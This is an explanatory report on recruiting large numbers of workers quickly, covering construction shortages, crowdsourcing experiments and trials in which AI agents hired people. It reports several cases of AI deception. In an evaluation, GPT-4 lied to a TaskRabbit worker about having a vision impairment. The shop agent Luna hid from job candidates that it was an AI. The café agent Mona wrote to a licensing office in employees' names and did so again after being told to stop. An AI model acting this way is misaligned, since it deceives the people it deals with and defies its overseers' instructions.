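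Most figures on the shortage come from the construction industry. The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade association, surveyed nearly 1,400 firms in the summer of 2025. Of the firms that were hiring, 92 percent had trouble finding workers, and 45 percent of firms said that shortages of their own or subcontractors' workers had delayed projects. The survey covered construction in general, including roads and offices.

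Associated Builders and Contractors, a rival association, estimated that the industry needed 439,000 additional workers in 2025 and 349,000 in 2026. Its model converts forecast construction spending into jobs and adds replacements for people who retire or leave. Because the model forecasts demand, it can't show how many jobs will stay empty. The 2026 estimate was lower, despite a boom in data-centre construction, because the association expected weaker growth in other kinds of building.

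Both associations lobby for more public money for training and more visas for construction workers, so evidence of a large shortage helps their case. Employers who report trouble hiring may also mean trouble hiring at the wage they offer. Pay is a useful second measure because firms don't raise it just to support a claim of a shortage.

Data-centre builders seem to pay more than other construction employers. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal cited the staffing firm Kelly Services as saying that people who moved into data-centre construction often earned 25 to 30 percent more than before. Skillit, a hiring platform for construction workers, put average pay on these projects at about $81,800 a year, 32 percent more than on other building work. Both companies earn money from recruitment. Longer hours may explain part of the gap in yearly pay.

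Electricians cost more to hire when they live far from the site. Suppose a local electrician earns $32 an hour and works 50 hours a week, with time and a half after 40. The weekly wage is $1,760. If a data-centre builder pays a travelling electrician a 30 percent premium, plus $120 a day for food and lodging seven days a week, the wage is $2,288 and the allowance is $840. The total is $3,128, which is 78 percent more for the same hours. A company whose building will hold billions of dollars' worth of chips can afford this, but a school or hospital that needs rewiring may not be able to match it.

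High pay has not removed the delays. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Oracle had pushed back some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, largely because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied any delay to the sites it needed to meet its commitments. The report doesn't show how much of any delay came from labour rather than materials.

### Why the supply of trades grows slowly

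The United States had about 819,000 electricians in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects roughly 81,000 openings a year over the following decade, most of them to replace electricians who retire or change occupation. It expects the number of jobs to grow by only 9 percent over the decade, or fewer than 8,000 a year.

Apprentice electricians and pipefitters usually spend four or five years taking classes and doing about 2,000 hours of paid work a year. They can pull cable and bend conduit long before they qualify, but only under supervision, and many states limit how many apprentices each qualified worker may oversee. If the limit is one to one, a contractor with 100 qualified electricians can train 100 apprentices at a time. In a four-year programme, 25 of them qualify each year if nobody leaves. Fewer than half of American apprentices finish, which would cut that to about 12.

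Contractors also have a weak incentive to train workers, because a firm that pays for an electrician's classes may lose the electrician to a competitor offering a few dollars more. A data-centre builder that needs people for two years gains little from starting a five-year apprenticeship, though a company planning to build for a decade has more reason to start one.

Licensing rules slow the movement of trained workers. Texas licenses electricians at state level, while Illinois and Pennsylvania leave licensing largely to local governments. Some states recognise each other's licences, but elsewhere a travelling electrician may have to apply again and pass another exam. The rules protect people from fires and electric shocks, so a buyer can't simply pay to skip them. A builder needs fewer licensed workers on site if a factory assembles electrical rooms and pipework in advance. That moves some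 of the work to people who can learn one repeated task in weeks.

### Skill, place and duration

| Case | Workers sought | Workers obtained | Time | Pay | Drop-out | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 census | Up to 500,000 at first, later just over 300,000 | 309,391 hired, 288,000 at the peak | Five weeks, after two years of recruiting | $18.50 to $29.50 an hour in three Maryland counties | About 35% between training and field work | 248 offices and three million applications |
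| Amazon, holiday seasons | 250,000 in 2025, over 300,000 in 2026 | Over 350,000 in a 2020 drive | About three to four months | About $20 an hour in 2026 | About 3% of hourly staff a week in 2020 | Warehouses, managers and returning workers |
| Hurricane Isaias | No published total | Thousands of line workers | Days | Usual wages plus overtime | No published figure | Mutual-aid agreements and equipped crews |
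| Data centres | 349,000 for all US construction in 2026 (a forecast) | No separate count | Months to years | About 25–32% above other work | No published figure | Contractors with full order books |

Buyers with money and a good organisation got hundreds of thousands of workers within weeks or months for jobs that people can learn in a few days, but they had to recruit far more people than they needed. When the work took years to learn, spending more mostly moved existing workers from one customer to another.

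Moving people helps when one region is short of workers and others can spare them. Utilities can lend line crews because a hurricane seldom hits the whole country, and the crews go home after a week or two. A construction boom that lasts for years in many states leaves few places to borrow electricians from. Duration also matters for simpler jobs, since a buyer who needs warehouse workers for a month can probably get by with one large intake, while a year-long project has to keep recruiting.

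These cases are a biased sample of attempts to hire many people fast. The census and Amazon's holiday drives are well documented because they are enormous and happen regularly. Both employers are also well known, so applicants could expect to be paid, and householders had some reason to open the door to a census worker. When an unknown company fails to recruit 5,000 people, nobody audits the attempt. Whitefish is publicly documented mainly because its contract became a scandal.

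The census losses may therefore not predict how many recruits an unfamiliar buyer would lose. Fear of the virus kept some recruits at home in 2020, so an ordinary drive might lose fewer. But a buyer without a known name, a local office or a supervisor whom recruits could call might lose more, and would probably have fewer applicants to replace them.

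## Experiments in coordinating strangers for pay

The Census Bureau and Amazon already had offices, supervisors and software for the people they hired. A buyer with none of these could still split a large job into many short ones and hire a stranger for each, but someone would have to combine the results and catch bad work. Researchers have been testing parts of this process since 2009, mostly with online work.

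### Ten balloons in nine hours

In December 2009 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places around the country and offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten positions. About 4,000 teams entered, although only 50 to 100 were serious. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes, having recruited almost 4,400 people in roughly the 36 hours before the contest began. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010), a paper by members of the team, describes how they won.

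The MIT team offered $2,000 to the first person who reported a balloon's correct position, $1,000 to whoever had invited that person, $500 to whoever had invited the inviter, and so on up the chain. In an ordinary contest, people have an incentive not to tell their friends about the prize, because a friend may win it instead. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) credits MIT's payment rule with weakening that incentive. A finder received $2,000 however long the chain was, and someone who lived far from any balloon could earn money by inviting people who lived near one.

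The offer seems open-ended, but each payment is half the one before. For a chain of r people, the total is

$2,000 + $1,000 + … + $4,000/2^r = $4,000 × (1 − 1/2^r)

which stays below $4,000 however large r is. A chain of four people costs $2,000 + $1,000 + $500 + $250 = $3,750. The ten balloons together therefore had to cost less than the $40,000 prize, and according to MIT News' *Searching for balloons in a social network*, the team gave the remainder to charity.

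People could cheat by inventing recruits. A finder who invited a false identity and then reported the balloon under that name would collect $3,000 instead of $2,000. The buyer would still pay less than $4,000, but the real people further up the chain would get less, and would have less reason to invite anyone if they expected this. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case, perhaps because the contest was so short.

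Invitations alone could not have produced MIT's 4,400 recruits from a handful of friends. Each recruit brought in 0.8 others on average, so one starting person led to about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 people before the chain died out. The recruits did form 845 separate chains and clusters, with an average of about five people in each. A buyer who wants to recruit thousands of people this way first has to reach hundreds by other means.

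### How much of the result was luck

Several members of the winning team later studied how reliable their method was. In *The limits of social mobilization*, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues simulated the search 500 times on a map of the American population. The simulated teams found all ten balloons in 89 percent of the runs. The median successful search took 2.3 days from the start of recruiting, close to the real team's two days, but some took far longer.

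Those results depend on the generous assumptions that each recruit alerts 400 other people, who watch for balloons without signing up, and that everyone notices any balloon within two kilometres. With fewer than about 200 such watchers per recruit, the searches did poorly. The watchers are partly a guess, but people like them must have existed, because the team's website had about 100,000 visitors and people outside any recruitment chain reported five of the ten balloons. The $2,000 may have attracted those people, but the payments for inviting others can't explain how they heard about the offer. Press coverage may have helped too.

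The US State Department's Tag Challenge of 2012 set a harder task than finding balloons. Teams had 12 hours to photograph five actors walking around Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington, using only a mug shot of each. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013) report in *Targeted Social Mobilization in a Global Manhunt* that the winning team used a similar payment rule and found three of the five, although none of its members was based in any of the cities. A buyer who needed all five parts of a machine could not use a delivery of only three.

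### False reports and sabotage

MIT received 186 balloon reports, 124 of which were false. *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* (Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues, 2012) describes sorting the true reports from the false as the hardest and most time-consuming part of the contest, and probably the decisive one. The team compared the claimed positions with the IP addresses of the people reporting them, examined photographs and contacted people directly. Some false reports were mistakes, but others came with staged photographs of someone posing as a DARPA official.

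Naroditskiy and colleagues then asked who should check reports if the buyer can't. In their model, whoever recruited the reporter checks the report at a cost c, and pays a penalty F for passing on a false one. If a share f of reports is false, checking is worthwhile when c is less than f × F, so the penalty must be at least c/f. If a check costs $10 and two-thirds of reports are false, as at MIT, a $15 penalty is enough. If only one report in twenty is false, the penalty has to be $200, because a recruiter who skips the check will rarely be penalised.

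The recruiter's share of the reward must also cover the checks on reports that turn out to be worthless. Among rules that divide a reward along the chain, MIT's halving rule needs the smallest total reward to do this, since the finder's recruiter always gets a quarter of the total. However, the model treats false reports as honest mistakes. It also assumes the buyer can collect penalties, which in practice probably means taking deposits, but many Uber drivers refused to pay up front even when they would have gained.

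Deliberate attacks do most damage when the pieces of work depend on each other. A false balloon report wastes time but leaves the true reports intact. In DARPA's 2011 Shredder Challenge, teams had to reassemble shredded documents, and a group from the University of California, San Diego, let an online crowd move the pieces. Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues (2013) report in *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* that attackers came back night after night and wiped out the group's progress. They also describe a smear campaign on Twitter against the winners of the Tag Challenge.

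In their own model, two rivals compete for one prize, and each relies on an open crowd that the other can attack. When a single attack could change the winner, the trailing side attacks with probability q, where q is the cost of an attack as a share of the prize, and the leading side attacks with probability 1 − q. The expected number of attacks is therefore one, and raising their cost only makes the trailing side more likely to attack and the leading side less likely. This result suggests limiting the damage from each attack instead, for example by preventing new workers from undoing others' finished work.

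Sabotage is a more serious risk for a buyer whose project many people oppose than for someone who wants a bench assembled, because an open call lets opponents take part. It was common even in harmless contests. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020), in *Impossible by Conventional Means*, list ten open challenges held between 2009 and 2018 and name false information or sabotage as an unexpected lesson of four of them.

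### Organisations assembled in minutes

Searching for balloons is easy to divide because nobody needs to know what the other searchers are doing. Most large projects are harder to divide. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) lists work with strong dependencies between people's contributions as an open problem for crowdsourcing.

In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues tried to coordinate strangers by copying film crews and disaster-response teams, whose members can work together on the first day because each knows what a camera operator or a firefighter does. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, built a web platform called Foundry. A project leader used it to define roles such as "user interface designer", group them into teams and assign each team a lead. Every task had a description, an expected duration, a list of the files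 it needed from earlier tasks and the name of the person responsible. When a worker submitted something, the person one level up either accepted it or sent it back with comments.

Foundry filled the roles from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. It emailed everyone on a list of suitable people, and the first to respond had ten minutes to read the details and accept. The median hire took 13.7 minutes, compared with 15 hours when a leader chose and interviewed someone personally. The 13.7 minutes does not include making the lists, for which applicants spent one to three hours on a test task and an expert reviewed each result.

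Three leaders from outside the research team each had six weeks and a budget. All three finished:

- A medical student's organisation built a tablet app that lets ambulance crews send details of an injured patient to the hospital, for $46,191.
- A group of game makers produced a storytelling card game with an accompanying app, for $6,650.
- An employee of the consulting firm Accenture got a web portal for planning client workshops, for $36,604.

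Together the organisations used 93 workers for 3,261 hours, at an average of about $27 an hour. Independent experts judged the products to be of at least average quality. The organisations were small, though, with a median of five people working on a given day. The researchers helped the leaders use Foundry and had no comparison group, so the study shows that the method can work but not how often it would.

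### Plans that changed midway

The three organisations changed their structure or task lists 566 times. Anyone could copy the current plan, edit the copy and send it to the person above them for approval, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. Team leads made about two-thirds of the changes.

Some changes came from what people learned during the work. Tests of the ambulance app showed that it didn't suit the most serious injuries, and the redesign added 15 tasks. The leader also wanted advice on American medical privacy law, which nobody on Upwork could give, so a web security engineer in Cairo learned the rules with help from a university compliance officer. The game makers hired twelve poets to write verses for the cards, found that the styles clashed, and hired another poet to make them consistent. At Accenture, the first head of one programming team couldn't produce a plan,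 so another member took over. That project later fell behind schedule and had to reduce the scope of its portal.

A task list written at the start would have missed most of this. The same researchers had earlier tried such lists with "flash teams", which followed a fixed sequence of steps and kept failing at open-ended goals. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, examined six teams building websites from fixed workflows. The workflows helped people see who was doing what, but often stopped them from adapting when the plan turned out to be wrong.

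A buyer therefore needs someone with the authority to change the plan while work is under way. An AI agent might do this well, since it can answer questions at any hour and keep track of hundreds of changes. It would still depend on workers to tell it what had gone wrong.

The leaders also stopped hiring strangers when they could rehire people who already knew the project, although they were free to hire someone new for every task.

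### What it costs to check the work

Giving the same task to several people is the simplest way to check the work, and often the most expensive. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97 percent of the time at three times the cost. *Cheap and Fast* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) found that it took about four ordinary Mechanical Turk workers on average to match one expert at rating the emotion in news headlines.

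Checking a sample of the work costs less than checking all of it. Buyers can mix in tasks whose answers they already know. If these make up one task in ten, the useful work costs about 11 percent more. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes arranging workers in a hierarchy in which each person repeats one task done by each worker directly below, so the buyer has to check only the few people at the top. If everyone does 20 tasks, this duplicates about 5 percent of the work.

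Duplication works better for questions than for physical jobs. A buyer can ask three people whether a workshop has the right power supply, but it makes little sense to have three crews assemble the same bench. Asking for photographs is a cheaper way to check physical work. *CommuniSense* (2015), a project that collected reports of road hazards in Nairobi, had to establish both that a picture showed the hazard and that the sender had taken it at the claimed place. A phone's location sensor can usually confirm the place, but people may disagree about how severe a pothole is. Faking a picture with an image generator is now much easier than staging one was in 2009.

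Photographs can work well as proof of work when they are hard to fake and pay depends on them. In an experiment in rural India, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (*Incentives Work*, 2012) gave teachers cameras with tamper-proof clocks. A pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each school day, and pay depended on the number of valid days. Teacher absence fell from 42 to 21 percent. The photographs proved attendance but did not measure the quality of teaching.

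In-person inspection finds more but costs more. If an inspector charges $60 a visit, checking every $120 bench adds 50 percent to the price, while checking one in three, the rate that deterred a purely selfish worker in the earlier example, adds about 17 percent. Even certain inspection doesn't prevent all losses. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 percent cut the share of spending that engineers couldn't account for from roughly 28 percent to about 20 percent.

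Holding payment until approval costs the buyer little directly. MIT owed nothing for the 124 false reports it received, although it spent hours on them, whereas the flash organisations paid by the hour and so paid for rejected drafts too. Delaying payment shifts some of the risk to workers, so an unknown buyer has to offer them more.

### Software as the supervisor

Foundry could hire people and pass files along, but human leaders made the decisions. In other experiments, software has done more of a manager's job. Bai, Dai and colleagues had a machine give half the workers in an Alibaba warehouse their lists of items to collect, while a person gave lists to the other half. The same rule decided who got which list in both groups. Workers thought the machine fairer, and those who got their lists from it picked items about 16 to 18 percent faster. They already worked for a human employer, so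 the result is more about accepting tasks from software than trusting an unknown AI buyer.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, mostly in the Philippines. An AI interviewed some applicants by voice and human recruiters interviewed the others, but people made the hiring decisions in both cases. The AI's interviews led to 12 percent more job offers and 18 percent more people starting work, and those hired were 17 percent more likely to stay for a month. These gains matter for large hiring drives, which lose many recruits between the offer and the first weeks of work. Neither experiment let an AI run a whole project, but AI managers of shops and cafés have since done so.

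### From online tasks to physical jobs

The balloon method transfers best to tasks that involve finding and observing things. Alex Pentland, a member of the MIT team, suggested using it to locate a power generator in an emergency. A buyer without a body could use it to find idle machines or vacant workshops, where a little hired labour achieves the most. The finders need only a phone, and a wrong report does little harm if the buyer checks it before sending a truck.

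The flash organisations are weaker evidence about building or moving things. Their workers sent each other files at no cost and could undo most mistakes. A crew that pours a foundation in the wrong place can't go back to an earlier version, and each of those 566 changes would have cost more if it had meant moving a wall or waiting for a part. They came closest to physical work when testing the card game. A worker sent sample decks by post to people who invited friends to play and recorded the evenings. AI agents can now do much of what the programmers and designers did, so an agent would most need to coordinate people doing physical work, which the study covers least.

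These projects also gained trust unusually easily. DARPA and MIT backed the balloon search, and Upwork handled the freelancers' contracts and payments. The tasks were harmless, and most took a few minutes or hours. If an unknown buyer promised $2,000 for a stranger's location, more people might call the police than report the location. A buyer with something to hide could hardly use MIT's method, which works by giving everyone a reason to tell others about the search.

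## Trials in which AI agents employed people

In the flash organisations and the Alibaba warehouse, people still decided what work to do and were responsible for the result. Since 2023, AI agents have taken over more of an employer's role, first in an online test and later on an office roof, in a shop and in a café.

### A CAPTCHA test in 2023

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals (later METR) tested whether the language model could gather resources and copy itself. In one run, GPT-4 got a Taskrabbit worker to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Vice reported that the model had "tricked" a person, although OpenAI had published only an outline of the test.

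The full record, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, shows how much the researchers did. They prompted GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. They gave it a Taskrabbit account, a false name (Mary Brown), a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what each page showed.

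GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker from the list. The worker had opened the account 16 minutes after saying hello. But logging in required another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 planned to delegate it to a second copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help and had the answer 14 minutes later, but the website showed another puzzle, and the worker asked GPT-4 if it was a robot.

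As far as the published record shows, nobody suggested the lie to GPT-4. It reasoned that it should not reveal what it was and should make up an excuse. The worker solved the second puzzle too, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 percent tip on a bill of $28.64. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, probably because a person had taken too long to answer it, and the researcher ended the run.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* objects that very few people who heard the story have probably read this record. ARC Evals says it let researchers help when the model was stuck for seemingly trivial reasons because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond those of the models of the time. Current models can operate a browser and read images themselves, so the test is now mostly of historical interest. The job was also entirely online, but the test did show that a stranger would take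 instructions and money from an unseen client through an ordinary gig platform, and would keep helping after becoming suspicious.

### A gym on an office roof

All the later trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives AI agents real businesses to run and publishes what happens. The company gains from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in its shop beyond marketing. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Andon Labs also opened a waiting list in September for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business to agents.

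Each trial is a single case, with no human manager running a similar business on the same budget for comparison. The press also tends to report the funny stories. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released much stronger models than those in the published results, so the mistakes reported in these trials are a poor guide to what an agent would do now.

Andon Labs started with vending machines run by AI agents. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents could pay Andon Labs to restock the machines, so they never had to look for workers. In early 2026 the lab gave its office agent, Bengt, a job that required finding a stranger to do the work.

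Bengt had to get exercise equipment assembled on the roof of the lab's office. The lab had already bought the equipment, and it gave Bengt a phone, access to a bank account and a camera view of the roof. Progkids' *How AI controls people (and so can you)* reports that Bengt first sent several requests through Taskrabbit and received eight refusals. The lab's staff read the messages and found nothing suspicious. Bengt had not told the workers that it was an AI, so the refusals are weak evidence that people avoid AI clients. The workers may have been busy or unwilling to assemble equipment on a roof.

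Bengt then tried Yelp, a directory of local businesses, and found a worker named Vadim, who arrived by the end of the week. Bengt gave him instructions over the phone, watched him through the camera as he worked, paid him and left a glowing review. A week is slow for a household task, but a busy person who had to contact nine or more workers might not have been much faster.

The lab says Vadim was paid ten times the minimum wage, which would be about $72 an hour on the federal minimum or over $190 on San Francisco's. Both are far more than movers or furniture assemblers usually earn, so the trial can't show whether anyone would have come for ordinary pay.

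Bengt did not tell Vadim that it was an AI or that it was watching him. The lab considers both omissions mistakes and intends to make sure its agent discloses these facts next time. When the lab phoned Vadim afterwards, he said he had already guessed, because the caller "sounded like a bot". He said he found it funny and liked the easy booking and fast payment, though he was talking to a client that had just paid him very well. Workers on RentAHuman, the marketplace for AI agents, at least know to expect an AI client.

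The lab also concluded that AI employers need their own rules. Anthropic has published a "constitution" for how its Claude models should behave, but it does not cover how Claude should treat people who work for it. Pay is one open question. Progkids gives the example of a place where the minimum wage is $12 an hour, the market average is $15 and a living wage is $18. An agent told only to save money would offer the lowest wage that anyone would accept.

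### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, is a harder test than assembling the gym because the agent has to manage the same people for months instead of a single visit. The lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a muralist. It monitors the shop through security cameras.

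According to Fortune (2026), Luna wrote job listings, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* adds that Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

Luna had more trouble running the shop than opening it. Particle.news' *AI Bot Luna Runs a San Francisco Store in Live Retail Experiment* reports that Luna failed to schedule a worker for one day. Early visitors found many candles and no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). A clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which Slashdot quotes, that Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check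 something in the back because he did not want to leave the sales floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. A reporter for the local news site SFGate wrote that people have to rubber-stamp every decision. The clerk described himself as almost running the store, alongside an AI with a checklist. These accounts could all be partly true. Luna may order greeting cards and change the rota without asking anybody, while the clerk handles whatever comes up on the shop floor and the lab steps in on decisions with serious consequences.

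The lab did step in over the worker Luna dismissed in August, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action over the worker's contract. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to SFGate, the worker had also left the shop during shifts and charged snacks to the store's card.

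Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026) gives the explanation reported by Time magazine, that the employee handbook had "disappeared" from the agent's working memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for months has to save older material and look it up again. Luna could still have looked up the rules, but nothing prompted it to. A simple program that counted late arrivals could have prompted it after the third, so this failure came at least partly from the tools around the model. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

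The shop has not made a profit. By mid-September Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to SFGate, and revenue was far below even the fees for running the AI model. The shop has probably cost more than the $40,000 drop in the balance. Five months of rent come to $37,500, and two full-time workers at $19 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, would cost about another $33,000 over the same period. Rent and wages alone would therefore total about $70,000, before any spending on stock. With so few sales, Andon Labs most likely pays some of the bills from another account.

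### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under the management of an agent called Mona, which first ran on Google's Gemini. Mona's instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona arranged electricity and internet, opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers, and advertised for staff on LinkedIn.

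Some of Luna's candidates did not know from the start that an AI was hiring. Mona's job advertisement disclosed this in its first line, and about 30 people still applied, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Mona passed over applicants with doctorates and technology jobs in favour of people who could make coffee. It interviewed Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience, by voice over Zoom and hired him. Luna may therefore not have needed to withhold that it was an AI, although some of the 30 may have applied because the job was a novelty.

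Mona's purchasing was much worse than its hiring. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's own list of examples. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too fast, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. It also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

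Besides over-ordering, Mona missed the deadline for ordering bread on some days, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. It also scheduled a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A buyer that has never made a delivery can easily forget to arrange access, and that omission does as much harm as any other failed step.

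Reports give different starting budgets for the café. Daily Sabah puts the original budget at a little over $21,000, of which less than $5,000 remained in the spring, after more than $5,700 in sales. Much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs. Nextgov/FCW reported that a screen in the café in June showed a drop from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486 kronor. The screen's figures began on 15 March, a month before the café opened, which may explain part of the difference.

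Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings, so setup costs can't explain the latest figures. Ten purchases averaging $10 would bring in $100, which probably wouldn't pay one barista for a full shift.

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. According to Grzelczak, the earlier model had been easygoing, while the new one checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. When Nextgov/FCW visited, most of the menu was unavailable, including cinnamon buns, which Mona had not ordered. This is too little evidence to compare the two models, especially since GPT-5.5 took over a café that had already spent much of its money, but it suggests that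 closer supervision of the staff did not fix the ordering.

### Mistakes by agents and refusals by others

Better models could prevent many of the agents' own mistakes, but they would not automatically change what workers, websites and public offices accept from an AI.

Most of the agents' mistakes came from poor memory or from not being in the room. Luna's lost attendance policy was a memory problem, as were Mona's repeat orders. A member of the lab's staff said Mona repeated orders because the model could take in only a limited amount of text, which no longer included earlier purchases. The problems with the electrical cover and the locked café door arose because the agents had only photographs and messages to work from. More cameras would help, as would staff who tell the agent what it has missed. Grzelczak did this when Mona bought a cold plate instead of the sandwich fridge he wanted.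 He pointed out that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop having them made early.

Some agents were also easy to exploit. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters talked the agent running an earlier vending machine into giving away all its stock. Andon Labs had handled the hardware and software for that machine. An agent that hires strangers has to negotiate with people who can gain a lot by finding the same weakness.

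Refusals are harder to identify. The eight Taskrabbit workers turned Bengt down, but apparently without knowing it was an AI. The Swedish police sent back Mona's first application for outdoor seating because of a faulty sketch, which Mona had generated without having seen the street. They would presumably have sent back an invented sketch from a human applicant too, and Mona later got the permit.

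Better planning does not get AI agents past identity checks. CAPTCHAs were one such barrier in 2023, although the worker got GPT-4 past the first one. Many Swedish services require BankID, a digital identity that banks issue to individual people. Mona could apply for the seating permit by itself only because the police website did not require BankID. Where a service does require it, a person has to log in and take responsibility for what the agent submits.

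PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of a lab employee, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After the lab told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. A more capable agent might impersonate people more convincingly, so greater capability alone does not solve the problem.

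Some of these errors burden suppliers and officials. After a mistaken order, Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. Willison objects that neither the suppliers nor the police agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a person should review any outgoing message or action that affects other people. Such a review would also protect the buyer, because a supplier who gets too many emergency emails may charge more or stop taking orders. But it would slow the agent down and require a person to be available whenever the agent is ready to act.

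### What people supplied

| Trial | Employer or account holder | Place and equipment | Money | Approvals | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | The researchers held the Taskrabbit account under a false name | A researcher acted as the browser | Debit card with $250 | A researcher carried out every action | A hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs |
| Bengt | No employer, since Vadim took a single job | Roof, gym equipment, phone and camera | Access to a bank account | None reported | None reported |
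| Andon Market | Andon Labs | Three-year lease, phone line and cameras | $100,000 and a company card | The dismissal, and by one account every decision | A reminder to look up the attendance policy |
| Andon Café | Andon Labs | The café and its equipment | About $21,000 or $28,000 | Few, by design | A staff member nearby for the till and technical problems |

Bengt's trial came closest to an agent turning money into physical work by itself, but it was also the smallest. It needed one worker for one visit, and the other things the job required were already on the roof. The shop and the café ran for months, and the lab had to back the agent in both.

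Andon Labs guarantees the wages of everyone who works in the shop and the café. It acts as the legal employer because an AI agent can't be one, and because the company does not want anyone's livelihood to depend on an AI's judgement alone. The 30 people who applied to Mona were therefore considering a normal job, except that the manager was an AI. If the wages had depended on a balance that fell 94 percent in three months, fewer people might have applied, and Grzelczak might have looked for other work by June.

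Luna's landlord also had a company to rely on. The lease costs $270,000 over three years, almost three times Luna's total budget of $100,000. An agent with the same budget and no company behind it would have had to pay much of the rent in advance or find a person willing to be liable for the rest.

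## Data from a marketplace built for AI buyers

In each Andon Labs trial, one company set up the agent and stood ready to step in if it got into trouble. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets anyone's agent look for workers. Its listings are public, so researchers could tally what buyers asked for and how many people applied. According to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder, Patricia Tani, developed the site.

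### How an agent hires someone

RentAHuman's software guide, on Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp*, gives the example of collecting a package from a post office for $35. An agent can open an account with only a name and an email address. It sends commands through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program operate another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The agent can search profiles by skill and price and message someone directly, or post the errand as a "bounty" and wait for applications. A single listing can have up to 500 places.

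To hire someone, the buyer normally pays into escrow, which holds the money until the work is finished. The worker sends proof, such as a photograph, and the buyer approves it and releases the money. In the guide's example of a job due on 1 April, the worker gets the money automatically on 3 April if the buyer does nothing. A dissatisfied buyer can open a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides.

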